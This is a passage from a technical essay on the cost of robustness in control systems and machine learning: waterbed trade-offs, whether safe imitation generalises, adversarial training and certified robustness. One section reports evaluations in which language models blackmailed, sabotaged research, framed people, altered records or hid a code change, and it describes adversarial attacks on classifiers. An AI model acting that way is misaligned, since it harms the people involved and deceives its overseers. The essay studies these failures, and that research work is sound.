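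Stability only partly explains why chunks work in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as a chunked policy. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera showed ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to averaging, because a chunked policy in effect combines several policies with different delays. A benefit from delay is consistent with the floor calculated above, which stays low for any delay if the plant is stable.

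Language models choose from a finite list of tokens (words or pieces of words). Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors in such discrete choices grow at most polynomially with length, and may not grow at all with a suitable training objective. The exponential result therefore doesn't transfer to a model that writes text.

### Is there a waterbed in a language model?

Engineers call the trade-off in Bode's integral the waterbed effect, because reducing sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others. The theorem relies on quantities that have no agreed counterpart in text, so the term is only an analogy when training a language model against one bad behaviour makes another more common.

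Frequency has no counterpart in a conversation, because no input passes through the loop and keeps its shape as a sine wave does. Gain has none either, since nobody has agreed how to measure the size of an input or an output. A norm on perturbations would have to determine which changes to a prompt are small. Adding the word "not" changes only three letters but can reverse an instruction, while a complete paraphrase may preserve its meaning. The paraphrase is the larger change if we count edited characters, and the added "not" is larger if we compare meanings, so a model can be robust by one measure and fragile by the other.

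The entropy versions of these theorems don't apply to language models. Entropy is well defined for text, but the theorems assume a disturbance that adds to the control signal and a plant with known growth rates. Without those, there is no conserved total and no reason why reducing one failure must increase another. The waterbed effect is therefore only an analogy when applied to a language model's behaviour.

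The exception is a language model that operates a physical plant, because it is then a causal controller like any other. If it takes a second to respond while balancing a one-metre stick, the effect of a push grows 23-fold before the first correction, however well the model reasons.

The analogy is still useful for deciding what to measure. Control engineers learned to check the whole frequency range whenever they improve one part of it, and AI developers can likewise test behaviours that a safety measure did not target. If a system keeps learning, Rohrs's example suggests checking it for slow drift even while its output looks normal. Some of the reasoning, such as the flat-optimum argument, also does not depend on frequency.

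The waterbed analogy can lead a developer to accept a loss as unavoidable when better data or a better training method would remove it. The analogy is also hard to refute, because someone who finds no new failure after a safety measure can always suppose that there is one where nobody looked. Even in control theory the amplification isn't universal, since an ideal LQR loop has none. A new language model often has more capacity and better data than the last, which resembles a change of hardware more than a new controller for the same plant. The analogy therefore justifies running a test, but it can't explain a loss that nobody has traced to a cause.

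### Five predictions

Control theory suggests five patterns that measurements on learned systems can confirm or contradict.

1. Small amounts of robustness are cheap. If a model is near its best nominal performance, halving the change made for robustness should cut the loss to about a quarter. A loss that stays proportional to the change, however small, would count against the prediction. A model that is far from its best may lose nothing or even improve.

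2. The cost rises steeply near the limit, as it did for the chemical reactor. Part of this pattern holds for any system. A developer can choose at random between two policies for each task, which gives the average of their nominal costs and at most the average of their worst-case expected costs. With the best available policies, each further unit of robustness therefore costs at least as much as the one before. If a measured curve becomes flatter instead, better policies exist in the middle of the range than the ones tested.

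3. The cost grows with the uncertainty set. A policy that meets a requirement for a large set also meets it for any smaller set inside it, so the best result for the larger set cannot be better. Training may still produce exceptions, as the search did for the three carts. The informative measurement is how fast performance falls as developers add kinds of attack or widen the range of conditions.

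4. Harder optimisation of nominal performance erodes margins, as tighter control and a faster filter did in Doyle's LQG example. For learned systems, the test is to follow one model through training and measure its tolerance of changes that the training objective leaves out. This is a tendency and not a theorem, and it would fail if tolerance kept rising along with the nominal score.

5. Fast, unstable environments with delay impose a floor that no training removes. Larger networks and longer training should approach the floor that follows from the plant's growth rate and the delay, and then stop improving. If a policy does better, it must be receiving earlier information, or the plant must differ from the model behind the calculation.

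## Is safe behaviour harder to learn than the task alone?

The five predictions concern how well a policy performs after training. A robust policy may also take more examples to learn than an ordinary one. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) used H∞ control to study this possibility. They started from a common finding about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking a button or steering a drone. An agent can often perform tasks it wasn't trained on, but often fails to perform them safely. The researchers argue that better training methods may not fully solve this, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

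### One plant, many tasks

The plant is x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw, where w is the disturbance, and the controller measures the whole state x. Each task is defined by the matrix Q in the cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so a new task changes which deviations matter most. The plant and R stay the same across tasks.

A learner imitates one of two teachers. The "unsafe" teacher is the LQR controller for a task Q, and the "safe" teacher is the H∞ controller, which minimises the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy. Both have the form u = −Kx, so the learner only has to find the rule that turns Q into the gain matrix K. In the theoretical analysis, the learner is given the teacher's exact K for every training task, so any error on a new task is a failure to generalise.

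### How steeply the controller changes with the task

The Lipschitz constant of such a rule is its steepest slope between any two tasks:

Lip(K) = max of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

When Lip(K) is large, two similar tasks can need very different controllers. A learner that copies the controller of the nearest training task, at distance h, makes an error of at most h·Lip(K). As Lip(K) grows, the training tasks must be closer together to keep this bound the same.

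One example is the plant x′ = 0.5x + u + w with controller u = −kx and cost qx² + u², where q defines the task and lies between 0 and 1. By a formula from Slutzky and colleagues, the H∞ controller has gain k = 2q for q up to 0.25. At q = 0.25, k reaches 0.5 and the controller cancels the whole deviation in one step, so k stays at 0.5 for all larger q.

| Task q | LQR gain | H∞ gain |
|---|---|---|
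| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The steepest slope is 0.67 for LQR and 2 for H∞. A learner that copies the nearest example needs 34 evenly spaced tasks for LQR and 100 for H∞ to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. For the plant x′ = ax + u + w with a between 0 and 1, the steepest H∞ slope is 1 + 1/a times the steepest LQR slope, so it is always more than twice as steep.

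In a plant with several states that don't interact, each LQR gain depends only on the cost of its own state. But the H∞ controller uses a single worst-case level for the whole plant, so changing the cost of the most vulnerable state can change the gains for all the others.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Slutzky and colleagues compares the two rules for plants of any size:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c·Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / [‖A‖·(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

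Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The number α, at most 1, measures how nearly one direction of the plant combines the slowest decay, the strongest actuator and the cheapest control effort. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The plant is strongly stable without control: ‖A‖ must be below 1/(1 + √2 + √2·‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖), which is never more than 0.414.
2. A, B and D are symmetric and commute with each other and with R, so the plant splits into separate one-state plants.
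3. In a direction that determines α, neither A nor D is zero.

The proof uses the Riccati equation to bound the LQR slope from above and the one-state formula to bound the H∞ slope from below. Dividing one bound by the other gives c.

The theorem doesn't show which rule is steeper when c is below 1, which happens whenever ‖A‖ exceeds α³/(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖). In one of the paper's simulations, ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, so c is 0.243/‖A‖, which is 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 and 0.61 when ‖A‖ is 0.4. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also estimated the slopes numerically, from thousands of tasks per plant. The H∞ rule was consistently steeper, both where c was below 1 and in random plants that didn't satisfy the assumptions.

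### When is the steeper rule really harder?

The ratio between the slopes can be large simply because the LQR rule is almost flat. In the one-state plant with a = 0.05, disturbances die out quickly, so LQR hardly acts. The slopes are 0.05 and 1.05, a ratio of 21, but both rules are easy to learn. With a = 0.9, both rules are much steeper, with slopes of 4.7 and 10, but the ratio is only 2.1.

Unstable plants, which the theorem excludes, can reverse the result. For x′ = 1.5x + u + w, the same one-state cost formula gives an H∞ gain of 1.5 for every task, because the most robust action is always to cancel the whole deviation. A learner could learn this gain from a single example. The LQR gain varies with the task, from 0.83 to 1.09. Unstable plants with several states may behave differently.

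The result also depends on how robust the teacher is. Slutzky and colleagues use the most robust controller that exists for each task. In the plant with a = 0.5, accepting a worst-case ratio 10 per cent above the minimum lowers the steepest slope from 2 to 1.36, so about half of the extra steepness comes from the last 10 per cent of robustness, which also added the most to the nominal cost.

Finally, a steep rule can be simple. The H∞ gains in the table lie on two straight lines, so a learner that fits straight lines needs only a few tasks. The Lipschitz constant measures difficulty for a learner that assumes nothing else about the rule, and neural networks often do better than such a learner. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is only a stand-in for generalisation, and they tested generalisation directly.

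### Three experiments

In each experiment, one student learned from a safe teacher and another from an unsafe teacher. Each student's outputs were then compared with its own teacher's on new tasks.

The first used random linear plants with 10 states and ‖A‖ = 0.5. In one version, a neural network directly learned the rule that maps Q to K, using 64,000 training tasks. In the other, it learned from sampled states and actions on 800 tasks.

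The second used a simulated quadcopter that flies to a target position. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and another has trained against an adversary that pushes the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The unsafe teacher ignores both dangers. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

The third used a language model that operates customer-management software through a browser. The teachers were two versions of GPT-5.2, one of which had seven safety rules in its instructions, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with too few digits. The student was LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 types of task and tested on six others.

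| Setting | Teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, learning K | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| | Unsafe | 13 | 14 |
| Linear plant, learning actions | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, resists pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

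For the linear plants and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 1,266 means the student's gains are typically off by 36 per cent, and an error of 14 means they are off by about 4 per cent. For the language model, the error is the share of the student's actions that differ from the teacher's.

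The pattern is clearest in the first two rows, where the safe teacher's student fitted its training tasks better than the other student did but failed on new ones. With 20 states the comparison is less clear, because the safe teacher was also harder to imitate on training tasks (188 against 46).

### What the students got wrong

Slutzky and colleagues chose imitation error because safety requirements change the reward that a policy can achieve, which would make rewards hard to compare. But the same imitation error can do different amounts of harm. In the one-state plant with a = 0.5 and q = 0.25, the worst-case cost is 0.50 with the H∞ gain and 0.69 with the LQR gain. A student whose gain is 36 per cent below the H∞ gain has a worst-case cost of 0.52, so it is still much more robust than LQR. A student whose gain is 36 per cent too high has the same imitation error, but its worst-case cost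 is 1.06, which is worse than LQR.

*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) proves that a student keeps the system inside a safe region if its teacher does so with some margin and the student imitates the teacher closely enough. The proof relies on Lipschitz constants that may be impractical to calculate.

A more specific weakness of the language-model result is that an action counts as correct only if it matches the teacher's text exactly, so a correct warning in different words counts as an error. The safe teacher took 324 more actions than the unsafe one over the same 270 task runs, about 12 per cent of its total, and it writes its warnings as free text. Differences in wording could therefore account for much of the 9-point gap. The share of new tasks on which the student broke a safety rule would be more informative.

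Some students also lacked information that their teachers had used. The language model was not given the seven rules, and the quadcopter's network received the quadcopter's state and the target but not the positions of the cubes. The network could learn where the cubes were only from the detours in the demonstrations. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from this missing information, and a developer could remove that part by giving the student the rules or a map.

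*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) extends this point to agents in general. Whether an action such as deleting a record is harmful depends on the authority the user has granted, which often doesn't appear in the text the model receives. The paper concludes that training cannot make actions safe, and that developers should limit an agent's permissions from outside the model. Its argument is strongest when the text doesn't include the permission. An explicit rule gives the model that information, although the model may still not follow it.

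### Do larger agents show the same gap?

Other evidence suggests that safe behaviour can fail to carry over to new settings. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action. The effect was clear on questions similar to the documents, weaker in chat tests and absent in agentic ones.

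The amount of data needed, however, depends heavily on what the examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22 per cent of cases. Training on 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1 per cent. The same improvement took only 3 million tokens when the examples were conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

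Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also obtained safer agents from chat data alone. They had a 27-billion-parameter model write 7,137 pairs of dilemmas from a document that describes how it should behave. The two dilemmas in a pair differ in one key fact, such as whether someone gave permission, and call for different behaviour. After training on the pairs, the model took unethical actions in 3.8 per cent of runs of an agentic test, down from 79.1 per cent. Its score for carrying out harmful requests in a second test fell less, from 22.6 to 14.8. In Lipschitz terms, the pairs concentrate the training data where the rule is steep. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the training also used detailed grading criteria that the model wrote.

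The analysis by Slutzky and colleagues also does not cover learning by trial and error. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a reinforcement learning method that learns from comparisons between whole sequences of actions. The method reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50 per cent in three small models, on tests unlike their training data. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues also report improvements well beyond the training domains in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026).

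These results show that safety training can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as the ability to do the task. Showing that would require a matched comparison like the one between the two teachers. The problem also remains unsolved in practice. After the progress on blackmail tests, Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and found that some frontier models altered records or hid a code change.

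The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) tested larger agents on 12 routine tasks that involved sensitive data, such as onboarding an employee, and scored both safety and task performance. According to TinyFish's *agents that complete the task can still leak*, the best model met about 85 per cent of the correctness criteria and 84 per cent of the safety criteria. By this measure, safety was no harder than the task. But only 40 per cent of the model's runs were both fully correct and fully safe, and agents leaked data even when their instructions explained how to handle it.

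### A price in data

A student that imitated the safe teacher perfectly would have the same nominal cost as the teacher. The extra training tasks are a burden in addition to the rise in nominal cost from using H∞ instead of LQR. A developer can reduce this burden with more data, better-chosen tasks or explicit rules, but none of these can change the total in Bode's integral. If the data are insufficient, the agent may still score well on ordinary tasks and fail only when a new task requires caution, so a test of the safety tax would not detect the problem.

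Reinforcement learning theorists count the trials a learner needs to find a policy that works for every set of transition probabilities within some distance of the nominal ones. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding such a policy can take more or less data than ordinary learning, depending on how one measures the distance.

With total variation distance, an adversary can move a fixed amount of probability to any outcome, however rare, so the learner doesn't need to know exactly how rare the outcome is. The worst-case data requirement is then no higher than for ordinary learning. With chi-squared distance, the amount the adversary can move depends on the outcome's nominal probability. At a distance of 1, it can raise a 1-in-1,000 event to about 3.3 per cent, but a 1-in-10,000 event only to about 1 per cent. The learner must therefore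 estimate the probabilities of rare events accurately, which can take far more data.

*A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) also gives a bound that depends heavily on rare events. It covers a model-free method that learns the value of each action from simulated trials. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/p⁶, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, so halving p multiplies the bound by 64. The bound also grows as 1/δ⁴ as the size δ of the uncertainty set shrinks. The growth in 1/δ⁴ can't reflect a real need for data, because the robust problem approaches the ordinary one as δ approaches zero.

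Other bounds have fallen sharply. *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) cites an earlier bound that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that factor is at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the corresponding factor is 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at the same γ. The newer proof assumes that the starting state soon stops affecting the system and that the uncertainty set is not too large. The larger figure therefore came from a loose proof or from cases that these assumptions exclude, and it doesn't show that robust policies generally need that much data.

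## What does a proof of robustness cost for a neural network?

With enough data, a developer can often train a network that withstands every attack tried on it, at some loss of accuracy. Requiring a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed usually lowers accuracy further. Researchers have measured both losses for longest on image classifiers, often using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

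The adversary may change every colour value in an image by at most ε. The usual limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, which people barely notice. The altered images within this limit form the uncertainty set. Three percentages describe a classifier's performance:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods.
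- Certified accuracy is the share for which the label is correct and a proof shows that no change within the limit can alter it.

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two, because an attack can miss a change that would have fooled the network, and a proof can fail for an image that is safe. Similarly, μ lies between its upper and lower bounds.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training minimises the average loss L over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

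average over images x of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ].

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. They alter each image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, while staying within ε of the original. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeat this throughout training.

The attack finds a bad δ but not necessarily the worst one, so the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee against a better attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provably robust networks, describes how defences have repeatedly worked against known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

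### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss may be unavoidable, and constructed an artificial example in which it is.

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 95 per cent of cases and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak. Each equals y·η plus independent random noise with variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time.

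An adversary who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then gives the right answer 0.1 per cent of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is correct 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

If a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can therefore be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy can be at most 76 per cent accurate.

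The factor of 19 comes from how often two kinds of input occur. After the attack, an input with label +1 whose first feature is also +1 looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that answers +1 is right only about the attacked input. The first kind makes up 95 per cent of the inputs in its class and the second kind 5 per cent, so each point of clean accuracy lost on these inputs gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

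More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution. The trade-off is also nearly linear, so this example lacks the first small gain in robustness at almost no loss of performance that control theory predicts for smooth cost functions.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this adversary does not produce proper adversarial examples. The odds support this objection, because after the attack the weak features typically favour the wrong label by about 65 million to 1, while the first feature favours the right one by only 19 to 1. Even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would therefore give the altered input the other label. The attack has in effect changed what the input shows, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 8/255.

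### Are real images like that?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in real image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes any colour value by at most 0.031. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy examples.

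They then proved that separated classes allow perfect accuracy and robustness together. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i)/r,

and choose the class with the smallest value. For an unaltered image, the correct class has the value 0 and every other class has at least 2. Moving the image by r changes each value by at most 1, so no other class can overtake the correct one. For CIFAR-10, half of 0.212 would give a radius of about 27/255, more than three times the usual attack.

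The measurement doesn't settle the dispute, however, because the theorem depends on the distance between all possible images, not just those in the collection. With thousands of features, even random samples are far apart. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the artificial example of Tsipras and colleagues, the closest pair from opposite classes would still differ by more than 4 in some feature. The example would easily pass the same test, although its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

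Their training results are better evidence. With ordinary training, one network reached 93.8 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0 per cent under a ten-step attack. With adversarial training, it reached 83.5 per cent on clean images and 43.5 per cent under attack. On its own training images, the adversarially trained network scored 99.8 per cent clean and about 93 per cent under attack. It was therefore large enough to be both accurate and robust, but most of the robustness didn't carry over to new images.

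Better training recovers some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. On the house numbers, this raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its accuracy under attack from 54 to 62 per cent. Because both rose, the method's original result was not at a limit.

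Later results support the same conclusion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, is 93.6 per cent accurate on clean images and 75.3 per cent accurate under AutoAttack. Larger networks and extra training data may explain part of the progress, but a limit set by the images would have applied to those models too.

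At 8/255, adversarially trained models are still on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap is 17.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the CIFAR-10 gap for exact matches is almost the same, at 7.9 points.

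Tsipras and colleagues are right that some distributions force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at this ε, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues, since better methods have removed much of the accuracy loss that once looked inherent. A small part of the loss could still come from photographs that are ambiguous even to people.

### How a certificate works

#### Bound propagation

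The simplest proof follows the whole uncertainty set through the network instead of testing single points. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the method, interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each input value with an interval from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, find the lowest possible result by taking the low end of inputs with positive weights and the high end of inputs with negative weights. Do the reverse for the highest.
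3. Pass both ends through the activation function. The common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.
4. Repeat for every layer. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no change within ε can alter the label.

A small network shows why this test can fail for a safe input. Its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and its two units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The label is correct if h₁ − h₂ − 0.7 is positive. With ε = 0.1, h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the test fails.

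But h₁ can be 1.3 only if x₁ is low, and h₂ can be 0.7 only if x₁ is high, so they can't both happen. x₁ cancels out of the margin, which is 2x₂ − 0.7 and never falls below 0.1. The input is safe up to ε = 0.15, but the intervals certify it only up to 0.075, half that. A robustness test that covers impossible plants is conservative in the same way.

A complete verifier removes the conservatism by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU's input is above or below zero. One case is enough for the small network, because both inputs stay above zero, but in a large network the number of cases can double with each unit. As with computing μ, no known method is fast on every problem.

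#### Bounds on the network's gain

Another certificate uses a bound on how much the network can enlarge any change to its input. If no score can change by more than K times the change in the input, and the top score leads by a margin m, then no change smaller than m/(2K) can alter the label. K is a Lipschitz constant, and it plays the same role as the H∞ norm in the small-gain theorem. As with H∞ norms, multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, so if a developer builds each layer with a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1.

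After training, this certificate takes only one run of the network per image, but it doesn't suit every architecture. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the central component of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer (a network built on attention) certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

#### Randomised smoothing

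This method works with any classifier, because it treats the network as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Let the network classify every copy, and answer with the most frequent label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify a radius of R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

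The radius is a straight-line distance, with all the colour values as coordinates. The formula holds because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the copies with the winning label fill one side of a flat boundary that lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the image. An adversary must move the image that full distance before the winning label's share of the vote falls to one half.

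With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample. Estimating p more precisely takes more computation. If the network gives all 1,000 copies the same label, a developer who accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error can certify a radius of 0.62. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, the radius rises to 0.95 at the same chance of error.

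This distance makes the method poorly suited to the standard test. An adversary who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. Certifying that radius takes so much noise that the network has trouble recognising images.

All three kinds of certificate prove only that a label is stable, so a network that confidently labels a cat as a dog can have a certificate for that wrong label.

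### The loss from robustness and the loss from proof

An adversarially trained network may be robust even if a verifier cannot prove it. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten images, and it certified none. Developers therefore train networks so that their robustness can be proved. This certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed by interval bound propagation. Recent methods combine this upper bound with the lower bound from adversarial training.

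*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained the same seven-layer architecture both ways. The table shows those results alongside some of the best from other methods, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet is an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% | – |
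| Seven layers, adversarial training (De Palma) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Seven layers, certified training (De Palma) | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Seven layers, certified training (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Seven layers, interval bounds only | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
| SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

Requiring a proof lowered the seven-layer network's clean accuracy by 23 points. De Palma's comparison doesn't include the same network with ordinary training, so we have to estimate the loss from requiring robustness without a proof from other studies. That loss was 10 points for Yang and colleagues' network and averages about 8 in Bunzel's comparison. On these figures, the proof accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the total loss.

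The certified network is also slightly less robust in practice, scoring 36.8 per cent under AutoAttack compared with 41.6 per cent for the uncertified network, which is better on every measure except the proof itself.

Certification reduces clean accuracy much less when the uncertainty set is smaller. At ε = 2/255, De Palma's certified network has a clean accuracy of 81.6 per cent, about 7 points below the adversarially trained network's 88.2, and a certified accuracy of 64.4 per cent. At 8/255, the gap in clean accuracy is 23 points.

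The accuracy is lost mainly during training, not because the verifier is loose. In the network of Melis and colleagues, accuracy under attack is only 0.9 points higher than certified accuracy, so attacks succeed on nearly every image that the verifier fails to certify. Interval bounds stay narrow only if the network avoids cancellations like the one in the small example, which rules out many accurate networks. Control engineers lose performance in the same way when they change a controller to satisfy a conservative test.

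Training with tighter bounds has usually given worse results than training with loose ones. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to discontinuities, which make the tighter bounds harder to optimise. Giving the loose bound less weight works better. In their tests on a larger set of images, reducing its weight at first raised clean, empirical and certified accuracy together, but below a certain weight, certified accuracy collapsed.

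No known theorem shows that a proof must lower accuracy this much. SortNet's certified accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of the seven-layer networks at similar clean accuracy, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.8 per cent for SortNet using generated training images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this ε, in which case the loss would come from the architecture.

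The ideal classifier in the separation theorem of Yang and colleagues has a known Lipschitz constant, 1/r, so its margin of 2 certifies the full radius r. If the classes of real images are as well separated as the samples suggest, a classifier exists that is accurate, robust and easy to prove robust, but nobody knows how to train it.

### Filters around a learned controller

An engineer can get a safety guarantee for a learned controller without proving anything about the network. One way is to add a safety filter, a small program between the policy and the plant that passes on safe actions and replaces the others.

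One common design uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The state may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h cannot fall. At every moment, the filter outputs whichever action meets this condition and is closest to the policy's own. For many plants, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time.

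If a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and h is its distance from the wall, the condition limits its speed to γh. The table compares two values of γ for a robot that starts 1 metre away and has to get within 10 centimetres of the wall. The last column assumes that distance readings arrive a tenth of a second late.

| Filter | Time to reach 10 cm | Hardest braking | With late readings |
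|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 s | none | hits the wall at 1 m/s |
| γ = 1 per second | 2.30 s | 1 m/s² | never touches the wall |
| γ = 5 per second | 0.94 s | 5 m/s² | hits the wall at 0.2 m/s |

The stricter filter more than doubles the time for this task, while the looser one adds 4 per cent but needs stronger brakes and faster sensors. These figures are calculated for an idealised robot. In practice, the delay depends on how often the policy selects an action that the filter forbids, so a robot that stays in the middle of the room isn't delayed at all.

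The proof that the robot never reaches the wall is correct for both filters, but it assumes that readings arrive without delay. With a delay, the robot hits the wall whenever γ times the delay exceeds about 0.37. The guarantee doesn't cover a delay that the model leaves out, as was also true of the simple feedback loop that was stable for every a below 10.

In *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions*, Delimpaltadakis, Mestres and colleagues (2026) prove that the lasting loss can be very small. Their controller gradually steers a plant towards the steady state that minimizes an objective, and a barrier condition keeps the plant within its limits on the way. If this optimal state is inside the limits, it remains a resting point of the filtered system. If it lies exactly on a limit, a modified controller has a resting point whose objective value is as close to the minimum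 as the designer likes. The filter can still slow the plant on the way there, as it slows the robot.

These results assume complete knowledge of the plant's dynamics. They also assume that the plant settles by itself whenever the control signal is constant, which excludes unstable plants such as the X-29.

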